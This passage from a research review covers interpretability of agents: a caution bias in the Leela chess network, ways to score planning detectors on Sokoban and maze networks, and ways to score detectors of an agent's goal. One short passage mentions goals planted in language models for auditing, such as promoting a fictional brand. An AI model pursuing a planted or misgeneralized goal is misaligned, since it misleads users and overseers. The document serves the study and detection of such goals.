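To measure the preference, the researchers used the hand-written evaluation rules of Stockfish 8, an older version of a rival chess engine. One rule scores the threats a player faces, another the safety of the player's king, and so on. For a rule $c$ and the readout $\pi_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, they computed the expected change in the score from one move:

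$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

where $s_m$ is the position after move $m$. Over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers leaned toward moves that make threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tried to reverse the shift. They found the direction in activation space that most increases the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations after layer 13 the opposite way. The push was half the typical length of those activations and was the same on all 64 squares. They chose this setting on a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles. The network then solved 71.7% of the 8,595 forgotten puzzles outside that set.

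This is good evidence that a preference related to caution contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show that steering released a suppressed solution in each case. With steering, the network solved 519 ordinary puzzles that it had missed before and failed 129 that it had solved. The published percentages imply that about 280 of the gains were forgotten puzzles and about 240 were puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles tend to reward bold moves, so a network that plays more boldly will solve more of them whether or not an earlier layer had found the answer.

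The results of steering at layer 2 also favour the researchers' account. Steering there, long before the network normally drops the solution, worked almost as well as steering at layer 13. In the forgotten puzzles that it recovered, the correct move's probability changed as usual through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain came in the last layer. A general boost to attacking moves would more likely have shown up in the middle layers.

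The measure of caution might also reflect something cruder, such as a tendency to avoid captures and checks. The researchers found that rules that distinguish those types of move tend to steer better. But three of their four rules about threats and king safety worked clearly better than this pattern predicts, and the fourth, about the player's own king, worked only slightly better. They say they don't know how the network implements the preference.

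### Does the network fail its own training signal?

If the search that trained Leela also avoided these sacrifices, the network would just be imitating that search accurately. The researchers tested this by running the search on every puzzle with its original training settings. It used a median of 861 visits per forgotten puzzle, and on average 93.1% of the visits went to the right move.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
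|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Search visits on the right move (mean) | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Right move's probability after layer 13 (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Right move's probability in the final output (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Right move leads after layer 13 | 43.7% | 76.7% |

In the forgotten puzzles, both outputs miss the win until the first move is played. In the puzzle position itself, the value output puts the chance of a win at only 21.6%, lower than that of either a draw or a loss. After the right move, the figure is 75.6%. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value output rates the position after the right move above the position after the move the network plays, which seems to agree with the search. But this comparison uses two new positions, each one move further on, so it doesn't show that the network rates the original position as winning.

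The researchers conclude that the network is at fault, not its training objective. The search result supports half of this conclusion by ruling out the explanation that the search would have trained the network to play the quiet move here.

The other half depends on what "training objective" means. Training lowered the average loss over positions from self-play games. A position that never occurred in those games adds nothing to the average, however badly the network handles it, and according to the paper, the forgotten puzzles most likely never did. So the network could have met its actual training objective as well as its size allowed and still failed on every one of them. The experiment shows that the network fails to generalize the search's judgement to these positions. This is a failure of the training signal only if the signal includes what the search would have recommended in positions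 outside those games.

The forgotten puzzles can also make the last layer look worse than it is, because the researchers selected them for being wrong in the final output. In the table, the right move leads after layer 13 in about 3,800 forgotten puzzles, and the last layer then replaces it with a wrong one. But in about 5,500 of the solved puzzles, a wrong move leads after layer 13 and the last layer corrects it. Even in these difficult positions, the last layer corrects more errors than it introduces. Training on average loss should produce a cautious adjustment like this, which helps on balance. This fits well with the researchers' explanation that the preference is sensible in ordinary games but causes errors in rare positions.

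A more direct test would use positions that occurred in self-play. Researchers could pick those where the search gave more than 90% of its visits to a sacrifice, and compare the final output with the layer 13 readout. These positions would not be chosen for the network's mistakes, so if the last layer still gives the sacrifice a lower probability than layer 13 does, the claim that it fails to match its training signal would be much stronger.

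The complete Leela engine, which adds search to the network, plays the right first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when search is limited to 8 positions and in 99.1% when the limit is 2,048.

### Rewarding results instead of imitation

If imitating a search makes the policy output too cautious for playing alone, rewarding it for results might help. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried this in August 2026 on BT4, the larger Leela network that Lin and colleagues studied. The network played against itself without search, and each move earned credit according to how much it improved the player's prospects:

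$$A(s,a) = \bigl(1 - v(s')\bigr) - v(s)$$

Here $v$ is the expected score, from 0 to 1, for the player about to move, and $s'$ is the position after the move, when it is the opponent's turn. At the end of a game, the actual result replaces the estimate. A penalty discouraged the network from dropping any move that the original policy output rated highly. Without a restraint like this, the network came to play the same opening line almost every time.

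After 2,000 training steps, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles and from 77% to 81% on forced mates in four. Playing strength hardly changed, with the best version gaining about 17 rating points, with a margin of error of 8. The researchers warn that even this gain is probably exaggerated because they picked the best of many versions.

Almost all the improvement came in positions where the original network had nearly chosen the right move. It chose wrongly at 6,840 positions in the puzzle set, and in 71% of them the right move was its second choice. Retraining fixed 1,595 of these errors, including about 41% of those where the original network gave the right move a probability above 0.3, but none of the 390 where it gave a probability below 0.05. This is partly a result of the training method, because a network that learns from its own games can't be rewarded for a move it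 never tries.

Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that rewarding results restores winning moves that the last layers had demoted. The near misses are consistent with this, but also with a small improvement anywhere in the network. Applying the layer-by-layer readout to BT4 before and after retraining would show whether the late shift toward caution weakened.

In the same study, the researchers trained another copy of BT4 directly on puzzle solutions as a control. Its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8%, much more than self-play achieved, but it lost about 258 rating points and scored only 22% against the original. The researchers attribute the weaker play to the narrow training set, which contains few of the positions that arise in the network's own games. Whatever the cause, a network can get better at puzzles while playing much worse. The gains from steering against caution were measured on puzzles,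 so they don't show that the preference for caution is a defect in ordinary play.

### What might the chess network be pursuing?

Winning is the obvious candidate for the network's objective. The value output was trained to predict game results, and it usually rates the better position higher once the move has been made. But the policy output misses wins that the network could have completed. Monroe and colleagues compared two ways of using one large Leela network. When it played the move its policy output ranked highest, it had a rating of 2,374 and solved 93.5% of puzzles. When it tried each legal move and picked the one whose resulting position its value output rated highest, its rating rose to 2,466 and its puzzle score to 97.2%. The policy output evidently doesn't always choose the move that the value output would rate best. However, the second method runs the network about twenty times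 per move, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. Missing a win is also compatible with having winning as an objective.

The policy output was trained to imitate the search, and imitation describes the network's play well in the kind of position it trained on. The imitation breaks down in forgotten puzzles, where the network gives a median probability of 15.9% to moves that would receive nearly all the search's visits. But these puzzles can hardly distinguish a goal of imitating the search from a goal of winning. In all but 49 of the 8,648, the search's top move is also the winning move, so a network with either goal should play it. A useful test set would contain positions where the search, with its training budget, settles on the wrong move. There is also no evidence that the network represents what a search would do, so imitation may describe how the network was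 trained better than it describes any goal the network has.

Cautious play fits the quiet replacements, the shift in the late layers and the effect of steering. But caution doesn't fit as a goal in its own right, because about a quarter of the ordinary puzzles that the network solves involve a sacrifice, and a player whose main aim was safety would have declined many of them. Caution looks more like a bias toward safe moves, which a player trying to win would also want in most games.

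The remaining possibility is that the network has no single goal. On this view, look-ahead raises the scores of some moves, caution and other learned habits raise the scores of others, and the network plays the move with the highest score. This fits the evidence best, because look-ahead affects the outcome in both sets of puzzles but determines it in only one. The view also resembles the proposal that the maze network adds up tendencies to move toward the cheese and toward the corner.

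This view rules out very little, since some mixture of influences could explain almost any move. It would be more convincing if researchers could use it to predict the network's errors. In new positions, they could measure how strongly look-ahead supports the best move and how strongly caution opposes it, then forecast which wins the network will miss. If the forecasts failed, the network might be better described as a player that aims to win and sometimes miscalculates.

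## Can these networks show whether a detector finds planning?

To score a planning detector, testers need some networks that plan and some that don't, and must know which are which without relying on the detector. Some of the networks studied so far meet this need better than others.

| Network | Training signal | Planning shown? | Procedure known? | Goal known? | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
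| Cheese maze | Reward | No | A few cheese-tracking channels | Disputed | Several groups have run the weights |
| Dead-end maze | Solved mazes | Depends on the definition | Yes, for most mazes | Yes, marked in the input | A second group has run the weights |
| Tree transformer | Correct paths | Look-ahead only | Largely, for one input order | Yes, marked in the input | Unconfirmed |
| Sokoban DRC(3,3), FAR.AI | Reward | Yes | Largely, from the weights | Roughly | Weights, checkpoints, probes |
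| Sokoban DRC(3,3), Bush and colleagues | Reward | Yes | In outline | Roughly | Unconfirmed |
| Sokoban ResNet, FAR.AI | Reward | Disputed | No | Little studied | Weights |
| Leela chess | Search visits for moves, results for value | Look-ahead in selected puzzles | Some attention heads | Unclear | Weights of many versions |

FAR.AI's release is the best documented. *Trained learned planners*, the page that accompanies the Sokoban networks, gives file locations for the best DRC(3,3), DRC(1,1) and ResNet, and lists trained probes and sparse autoencoders. The files are in FAR.AI's online repository, *learned-planner* (2024), which includes the main DRC(3,3) network, at least one of the four extra training runs, or seeds, that the group later used to check its account, and five runs of DRC(1,1). The July 2024 upload is labelled "Upload all the checkpoints", so it probably includes copies from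 early in training. Testers should check which training steps are there, and whether the other three DRC(3,3) seeds are too, before designing a test that needs them.

### A scoring procedure

A fair test would give the detector a network's weights, a way to run the network, and the game it plays, but not the published probes or channel labels. For each property (look-ahead, a plan, planning, search), the detector would return a number from 0 to 1, and the testers would use other networks to set the cutoff for "yes" in advance. The detector should also support each "yes" with checkable evidence. For a plan, it could predict moves in new positions and propose an edit that will change them. Without this requirement, it might answer "yes" just because a network is recurrent.

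The testers would then count

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{planners flagged}}{\text{all planners}}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{non-planners flagged}}{\text{all non-planners}}.$$

A detector's false alarm rate matters as much as its hit rate, because a detector that always answers "yes" finds every planner. Suppose a detector flags all five planners in a test and two of the ten non-planners. At the same rates, on 100 networks of which ten plan, it would flag all ten planners and 18 of the 90 non-planners, so only about 36% of the networks it flagged would be planners.

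The right answer depends on the property, and networks that appear in neither column below should stay out of the count.

| Property | Should get "yes" | Should get "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | Sokoban DRCs, tree transformer, Leela on the selected puzzles | Untrained copies |
| Plan | Sokoban DRCs | Untrained copies |
| Planning | Sokoban DRCs | Untrained copies |
| Search, strict sense | None agreed | Tree transformer, dead-end maze network |

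With no agreed example of strict search, testers can measure a search detector's false alarms but not its hits.

The dead-end maze network shows why the definitions have to come first. In FAR.AI's Sokoban agent, a route that runs into a wall fades, which is part of the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. But dead-end filling also removes corridors because of where they lead. If the fading counts as evaluation, it is hard to explain why the filling doesn't, so the maze network is a safe negative example only when testing for strict search.

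### A baseline: does extra time help?

A detector that examines a network's internals should do better than a test that ignores them. The obvious behavioral test is to give the network thinking steps and see whether it solves more levels. This test correctly identifies planning in FAR.AI's DRC(3,3), whose solve rate on medium levels rises by 4.7 points, and in the DRC(9,1) that Bush and colleagues trained, which gains 5.3 points from five thinking steps.

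Their DRC(1,9) gains only 0.8 percentage points. That would be a net gain of eight levels out of 1,000, the number they used for their main agent. If the network newly solved 30 levels and newly failed 22, chance could easily explain the difference. Yet they could read plans in this network and edit them to change its route. A detector that reliably flagged DRC(1,9) would therefore find planning that the baseline could miss.

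The baseline also can't be used on Leela, the ResNet or the cheese network, because they have no memory in which to continue a computation. It can give false positives too, as with the dead-end maze network, which solves larger mazes when given extra iterations but doesn't search in the strict sense.

Testers should also fix the number of thinking steps beforehand, because extra steps don't always help. Taufeeque and colleagues show one level that their agent solves with up to 16 thinking steps but fails with 32 or more, and another that it solves only with 128. For each collection of larger or unusual levels, they tried seven settings and reported the best. On the Microban collection, the solve rate rose from 31.0% to 31.6% at 64 steps, which is one extra level out of 155. Trying seven settings and keeping the best will often produce a gain that small by luck.

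### Strong play is no guide

It is tempting to take strong players as planners and weak players as controls. The training records that Taufeeque and colleagues published show why this would go wrong:

| Network | Training steps | Standard levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| ResNet | 1 billion | 95.4% | 50.0% |

The two networks play about equally well. By this stage the DRC already benefits from thinking steps, but it is unclear whether even the fully trained ResNet evaluates plans. DRC(1,1) plays worse than the ResNet, but there is better evidence that it works on its plans over time. Its plans improve during thinking steps, which also remove about 60% of its early pacing. A network that plans may still play weakly because it plans badly or not far enough ahead, and one that plays well may be relying on very good rules of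 thumb instead.

### Negative controls

The simplest control is to run the detector on an untrained copy of the same network. A detector that finds plans in any network with a grid-shaped memory would find them there too. Such false positives can occur because random filters still pass on information about the board, which is probably why the probe for Leela's third move beat guessing even on a network with random weights.

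Untrained agents wander, so a probe for their future moves may fail simply because those moves follow no pattern. A stricter control would use the untrained network's activations to predict the trained agent's moves on the same boards. Bush and colleagues compared their edits with edits along random directions, but in a network that plans. That comparison controls for the edit but doesn't measure how often the whole method would find planning in a network that doesn't plan.

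Untrained copies are still an easy test, since a detector could pass by detecting whether a network has had any training. Early checkpoints are a harder test, but no single checkpoint marks the start of planning, so it would be arbitrary to label one "no" and the next "yes". In FAR.AI's agent, the competition between directions took shape between 10 and 19 million steps. Bush and colleagues found that the plans in their agent became readable gradually, and that even after 50 million steps the probes did somewhat worse than on the finished network. Instead of labeling checkpoints, testers could check whether the detector's score rises as the plans develop, but a detector of skill would pass too, because skill rises over the same period.

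Testers could also build networks that can't plan far ahead. In a network with no memory and two layers of 3 × 3 filters, each activation depends only on squares up to two away in each direction. If the network chooses its move from the activations at the agent's own square, it can't take account of a target six squares away. It could still learn to play well on levels where short-sighted moves are enough. Any detector that reported a long planned route in this network would be wrong, and the testers would know this from the design alone.

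The detector's results on disputed networks, such as the ResNet and the cheese network, are worth publishing separately. If testers counted a positive result on the ResNet as a false alarm, they might be marking a correct result as an error.

### Circular labels

Much of the evidence for these labels came from probes and interventions. A detector that trains a probe to predict future box pushes, then edits the network's activations along the probe's direction, would repeat the experiment that produced the Sokoban label. Agreement between the detector and the label would mainly show that the experiment can be replicated, and both would be wrong if the experiment were misleading.

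The gain from thinking steps, the pacing and the results on corridor levels are behavioural evidence. They come from watching the agents play, so they don't depend on any probe, but on their own they could have other explanations.

The weights of FAR.AI's agent provide further evidence that it plans. This evidence isn't fully independent, because the researchers first labelled the channels by comparing activations with later moves. But they then found that the kernels between channels copy a move one square forward or backward in the direction the label predicts, which would be unlikely if the labels were wrong. The network's failure on large boards, and its recovery when the researchers strengthened the kernels, also fit this account. Together, the agent's behaviour and weights are strong enough evidence that a tester could call it a planner without relying on the probe results.

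The independent evidence of planning is weaker for the other networks. For the agent that Bush and colleagues studied, it is behavioural. For Leela there is hardly any, because the network can't take thinking steps and nobody has traced its look-ahead through the weights. The evidence that Leela looks ahead comes from swapping activations, cutting attention links and training probes, so a detector that uses those methods on Leela would largely be checked against results from the same methods.

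Testers could reduce the problem by grading each detector only on labels that are justified without evidence from its own method. For a detector that reads only weights, they could use labels from probes and behaviour. For a detector built on probes, they could use only FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) and its sister runs, where the evidence from weights is strongest.

### How much would five hits prove?

Suppose a detector is right on all five DRC(3,3) seeds. If its true hit rate is $p$ and the five networks are independent examples, the chance of this is $p^5$. The lowest hit rate that remains plausible, at the usual one-sided 95% level, is the one for which that chance is 5%. For $n$ hits in $n$ attempts,

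$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Hits without a miss | Hit rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

A detector that identifies all five planners it is tested on could still miss almost half of all planners. If it misses one of the five, the lower bound on its detection rate falls to 34%. Similarly, a detector that raises no false alarms on ten controls could still have a false-alarm rate of 26%.

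Even the 55% bound is too high, because the five seeds are not independent. They share a design, a game, a reward and a training program, so a detector that works on one will probably work on the rest. If it always gave the same answer on all five, they would count as a single example, and the bound would fall to 5%.

Counting families of networks would be better. Three families have a positive label for look-ahead: the Sokoban agents, Leela and the tree transformer. A detector that succeeded on all three would have a bound of 37%. Only the Sokoban family has a positive label for planning. These families are well known partly because the available tools found something in them, so they aren't a random sample and probably make detectors look better than they are.

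Training more seeds would take fairly little compute. DRC(3,3) solves 95.4% of standard levels after 100 million steps, a twentieth of its full training. Training 29 new copies to that point would take 2.9 billion steps, less than one and a half times the number FAR.AI used for each network. Testing a detector on them could establish a hit rate of at least 90% for DRC(3,3) networks that play Sokoban, but not for other designs or games.

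### Famous networks and easy ones

The Sokoban weights have been public since July 2024, and Taufeeque and colleagues have published a description of almost every channel. Anyone who builds a planning detector is likely to try it on this network and adjust it until it works, so its success there wouldn't show that it can find planning in a network it wasn't tuned on. It would help to test the detector on networks trained from new random seeds and kept from the developer by someone else. Testers could also shuffle the order of a network's channels and rearrange the weights to match. The network would play exactly as before, but a detector that relied on the channels' original positions would fail.

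However, using new seeds would not make the networks harder to read. The DRC keeps information about each square at the matching place in its grids, often in a single channel. Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the agent, but every interpretable feature they found was already in a single channel. For the agent's next move, the autoencoder features scored 5.9 points lower on F1 than the channels. So a detector could easily succeed on the DRC and fail on a network like HRM, the maze model whose route is spread through its internal state.

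Bush and colleagues acknowledge that their probes rely on this layout. They expect it to be absent from agents built from fully connected layers, such as some that control simulated robots, so a probe of those agents would have to read a whole layer at once.

### Could ForageWorld widen the set?

The agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) would be harder cases. They forage in ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 arena, and see only a 9 × 11 window of it at a time. They have to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. An agent earns 0.5 per step while its health, food, drink and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. The main design is a recurrent network whose memory is 512 numbers with no grid layout. The researchers trained each version with five random seeds.

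In a new arena, the agents explore in widening loops and later return directly to food they have found. To estimate how far ahead an agent plans, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a linear decoder on the agent's memory to predict its position some number of steps later. They fitted the decoder on the first 75% of each episode, tested it on the rest, and compared it with a baseline built from the agent's average displacement.

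This isn't enough for a positive label, and the researchers' phrase "planning-like behavior" is about right. An agent walking east will probably be further east in ten steps whether or not it has a plan, so a fairer baseline would use its current heading and view. In some versions, training also rewarded the network for tracking its own position, which makes positions easier to decode for reasons unrelated to planning. Even accurate decoding would meet only the predictive condition for a plan.

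For now these agents belong with the disputed networks. The researchers link to their code, so others could train new agents, edit the destination that the decoder reads, and see whether the agent goes to the new one. If it did, the set would gain a second game and a design without a built-in map.

### Methods that come close to a detector

The procedure Bush and colleagues used is the closest thing to a planning detector that researchers have tried on these networks. They guess which concepts an agent might plan with, probe for them, watch whether plans form and improve, then edit the plans and check how the agent behaves. They believe the procedure could work for any agent trained without a built-in model of its environment. For Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, they suggest probing for the bricks the agent means to remove with its next ten hits, then editing the plan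 to make the agent drill through the wall somewhere else. The procedure is not yet an automatic detector, because a person has to choose the concepts and judge the pictures of the plans.

The method gave a positive result for three DRC designs in Sokoban and a preliminary positive result for a ResNet. The researchers also tried its first stages on a DRC(3,3) that plays Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a 13 × 13 maze while ghosts chase it. The probe for the agent's direction, which had worked in Sokoban, found little. After some experimenting, they could decode which squares the agent would step off within the next 16 moves. They suspect this only correlates with what the agent uses to plan, because its plans often seem to end at a particular pill or ghost rather than after a fixed number of moves.

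The Mini PacMan result suggests that a detector can miss a planner if it tests for the wrong concept. It also suggests that testing many concepts until one works will produce more false positives, unless testers run the same search on the controls.

FAR.AI has a more automatic method, though its purpose was to label channels. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well each channel ranks the squares where a given move will happen above those where it won't. They labeled channels that scored above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. In four more networks trained with different random seeds, this found 28 to 36 channels per network that track future moves of the boxes or the agent. A detector could report a plan whenever enough channels pass. But the researchers checked the method against hand labels only on their main network, then applied it to networks of the same design, which they had good reason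 to expect would plan.

Neither group reports a false-alarm rate on networks known not to plan. Running FAR.AI's labelling method on untrained copies and the earliest checkpoints would take few resources and would start to measure that rate.

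## Can these networks show whether a detector finds the right goal?

A report that a network pursues the cheese is harder to mark than a report that it plans, because a goal matters most in situations that training did not include. Ground truth about a goal requires:

- a statement of the goal precise enough to predict behaviour;
- evidence for that statement from outside the method being scored;
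- situations in which rival goals predict different actions.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a formal version of the last requirement. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, and let $\tilde R$ be a rival goal. The level offers no training pressure against the rival if every policy that is best for $\tilde R$ is also best for $R$:

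$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

When the cheese is on the way to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner also reaches the cheese. Testing a detector requires a task where no policy is best for both goals. Otherwise the network can serve both, and watching it won't show which one it pursues.

The cheese network comes closest to meeting all three requirements. Researchers have recorded its choices in 5,239 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide, and those records are independent of any detector that reads only the network's internals. However, there is no agreed statement of the network's goal. For the maze solvers whose input marks the endpoints, the goal is exact, but there are hardly any rival goals to test it against. For the Sokoban agent, the rival goals are fairly precise and the weights provide outside evidence,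 but researchers have published only one of the tests that would distinguish between those goals. Leela is the weakest case, because winning and imitating the search would lead to the same move in nearly all the positions studied.

### Forecasts instead of wording

The easiest way to score a reported goal is to compare it with the training signal, but this assumes that the network learned the intended goal, which is what the detector is supposed to check. If training rewarded reaching the cheese, "reach the cheese" would be scored as correct even if the network had learned a different goal.

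*Minimax Regret* describes networks that were all rewarded for reaching the cheese but were trained with different shares of mazes where the cheese lay away from the top-left corner. Under standard training, the networks kept heading for the corner in test mazes until that share reached about 10%. If a detector were graded against the reward, "cheese" would count as the right answer for every network, including those that headed for the corner, so the detector could get a perfect score without examining any of them.

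A better test asks what the network will do. For each held-out situation $i$, the detector uses its reported goal to give a probability $q_i$ to each possible outcome. If $y_i$ is the actual outcome and $b_i$ is the forecast of a simple baseline, the detector's score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\log q_i(y_i) - \log b_i(y_i)\bigr].$$

A positive score means that knowing the reported goal improves on the baseline. The logarithm makes a confident wrong forecast very costly.

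*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores goals in much the same way, with random choice as the baseline. In its example, the cheese is to the left or right of a mouse that goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse's goal is the cheese has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the goal scores 0.19. If the mouse always went toward the cheese, the goal would score 0.69. The prediction includes an adjustable number for how reliably the agent pursues the goal, so a clumsy agent can still get a positive score.

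This approach needs two extra rules. Testers must report whether an agent seeks or avoids its target, because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese is just as predictable and also scores 0.69. They should also describe goals as outcomes on the board rather than as moves, because any deterministic agent perfectly fits the "goal" of making exactly the moves it makes.

The held-out situations should also differ in kind from the ones the detector has seen. MacDermott and colleagues studied agents rewarded for reaching any square in a strip. The agents went to the nearest squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares fitted their behaviour better than the real reward did. Blocking the nearest squares would distinguish between the two descriptions.

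Ordinary levels can also make it hard to tell whether an agent pursues something as a means or as an end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. Only the surplus of keys distinguished an agent that pursues keys from one that pursues open chests.

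### Marking a report on the cheese network

For example, a detector for the cheese network would forecast whether the mouse will reach the cheese in each of the 5,239 mazes. The last three rows of the table use the accuracy of statistical models from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, as if a detector had reported the same rule.

| Reported goal | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
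| Go to the corner and ignore the cheese | 28.6% |
| Reach the cheese | 71.4% |
| Reach the cheese if it is close enough to the corner | 77.3% |
| The same, but also weigh two distances from the fork to the cheese | 82.4% |
| Weigh all six distances that are informative on their own | 84.1% |

A detector that answers "reach the cheese" should get no credit. That answer matches the training signal exactly, but it predicts the network's behavior no better than always guessing the more common outcome. A detector should get credit only if its predictions are more than 82.4% accurate, because a formula using three distances reaches that accuracy without access to the network's internals. The threshold could arguably be 84.1%, the accuracy with all six distances. The researchers dropped the other three because their estimated effects kept changing sign, but distances whose effects are hard to interpret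 can still improve predictions.

The comparison must also be fair to the detector. The three-distance model was fitted to about 4,200 recorded runs. A detector that reached 80% from the weights alone would have found something real about the network. Testers should therefore refit the model on as many runs as the detector received and use that result as the baseline.

Measuring small differences in score takes many mazes. With about 1,050 held-out mazes, the margin of error around 82.4% is roughly ±2.3 percentage points, so a detector that scored 84% might have done better only by chance. With 5,000 new mazes the margin falls to about ±1 point, and a program can generate as many mazes as the testers want.

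Testers should also run the mouse many times in each maze. Its moves are partly random, so if it reaches the cheese in 60% of runs, no forecast for that maze can be right more than 60% of the time. Repeated runs would show how far above 82.4% a forecast's accuracy could go. If it could go only slightly higher, accuracy in these mazes can't distinguish a good detector from the formula.

In that case, testers would need other situations, such as mazes with two pieces of cheese, one near the mouse and one near the corner. The formula was fitted to mazes with one piece and has no rule for combining the distances to two. A detector that had found what attracts the mouse should still be able to predict what it will do.

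### Retraining with a known change

Retrained networks provide a different kind of evidence, because researchers know exactly what they changed in training. Existing examples include the maze networks trained with other cheese regions. Presumably, the pull of the corner weakens as the region gets larger, and a good detector should rank the networks accordingly.

The published statistics don't support such a simple answer key, because the effect of the cheese's distance from the corner shows no clear trend across region sizes. In the model fitted to each network, the coefficient for that distance is −1.94 for the 3 × 3 region, −1.28 for 5 × 5, −2.29 for 13 × 13 and −1.73 for 15 × 15, where a more negative number means distance discourages the mouse more. The researchers warn against relying on the size of such coefficients, and with only one network per region, chance differences between training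 runs could hide a real effect. Testers could instead run two of the networks in the same mazes and check whether the detector predicts where their choices will differ.

The networks in *Minimax Regret* are better suited to this test. For its corner task, the researchers trained eight networks from different random seeds at each setting, which makes it easier to separate the effect of training from chance. They also placed the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze layout and mapped how well a network did with each. Researchers could test a detector by using it to predict that map before looking at the results.

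The existing Sokoban example comes from Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained agents with different penalties for doing nothing. Agents with smaller penalties waited more and paced less. This could mean that their goals include a lower penalty for waiting, or only that training strengthened a habit of waiting while a plan is unfinished.

Levels that can no longer be solved would help distinguish these explanations. Once no more boxes can reach targets, extra time to plan has no value. An agent that pursues the full reward should then stand still if the penalty per step is 0.05 for waiting and 0.1 for moving, since this saves 5 points over 100 steps before discounting. If both penalties are 0.1, it has no reason to prefer waiting or moving. The published counts leave out cycles after the last box is placed, so they don't show what the agents did then.

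### A graded Sokoban family

A more informative set of Sokoban agents would differ only in the step penalty. Testers would also need boards where the size of the penalty changes the best solution. Suppose a board has a 29-step solution that places its first box at step 20, and a 31-step solution that places its first box at step 5. Both place the second and third boxes at the same times. With the usual rewards and a discount of 3% per step, the better solution depends on the penalty:

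| Step penalty | Solution with more discounted reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 steps | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 31 steps | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 29 steps | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 29 steps | 0.20 |

The preference reverses at a penalty of about 0.06, so agents that pursue the full reward should switch solutions once the penalty passes that value. Agents that only connect boxes to usable targets have no reason to switch. Because the advantages are small, an agent could roughly pursue the full reward and still choose wrongly on one board, so testers would need many boards. The agents trained with penalties of 0 and 0.3 would be the clearest to compare.

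A second set of agents should use a discount close to zero, so that the discount doesn't mask the effect of the penalty. The agents in this set with no penalty would also help show whether short routes come from the network's design.

Four penalties, two discounts and five seeds would make 40 networks. Training each for 50 million steps would take 2 billion steps in total, as many as FAR.AI used for its main agent. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that related recurrent networks solved between 79% and 97% of standard test levels after 50 million steps, depending on their size and shape. DRC agents might need more training before their plans become easy to read.

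The testers would know each agent's penalty, but they would still have to infer its goal. An agent trained with a penalty of 0.3 might take short routes because it avoids steps, or because short routes connect first. The answer key should therefore record what each agent chose on the test boards. Testers should also hide the penalties from the detector, because it could easily produce a plausible report about saving steps from the penalty alone.

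When researchers plant a goal in a model, they can be more certain what a detector should find. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes small add-ons that make language models promote, for example, a fictional dessert brand, and checks that they do so only on the intended prompts. But *AuditBench* found that planted behaviours were easier to uncover in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations, so a detector's success may depend on how the goal was planted.

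### When there is no single goal

One objection is that a network may have no single goal to recover. The cheese network may have several context-dependent goals or a collection of habits. *Goal Misgeneralization* trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The part of the agent that chose moves and the part that estimated future reward learned different stand-ins for the coin.

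The objection is a good reason to let a detector report a mixture of goals, or none, but either report must still predict behavior. "The cheese 71.4% of the time and something else otherwise" accurately describes the mouse in these mazes, but it doesn't identify the mazes in which the mouse will go to the cheese. A useful report of a mixture would specify when the network pursues each goal. A report of "none" should describe the habits that replace a goal precisely enough to predict what the network will do.

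A detector that can report mixtures could keep adding conditions until its report fits every recorded run. The best protection is to test the report on held-out situations of a new kind, such as mazes with two pieces of cheese, because conditions invented to fit old mazes are unlikely to work there. A detector could also err the other way and report "none" for every network. The maze solvers with marked endpoints would expose this, because their route moves when someone moves the marked end.

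If a mixture of goals and a list of habits forecast the mouse's choices equally well, they should get equal scores. Testers would then have no behavioural reason to prefer one description, which limits what the method can settle. A detector that forecasts those choices well is still useful under either description.

### Reading beliefs as well as plans

An agent can also miss its goal because it is wrong about where things are. Arghal and colleagues tried to account for this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model they asked to navigate grids written as text. They trained small neural networks as probes to read the model's beliefs about what each square contained from its activations. The probes were correct about 70% of the time, and tended to place the agent and the goal near their true positions rather than exactly on them.

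On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best moves on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many mistakes come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the same mistakes would also count as correct on a scrambled map. Overall, the model's moves also matched the best moves on the real grid slightly more often than those on the decoded map, at about 87%.

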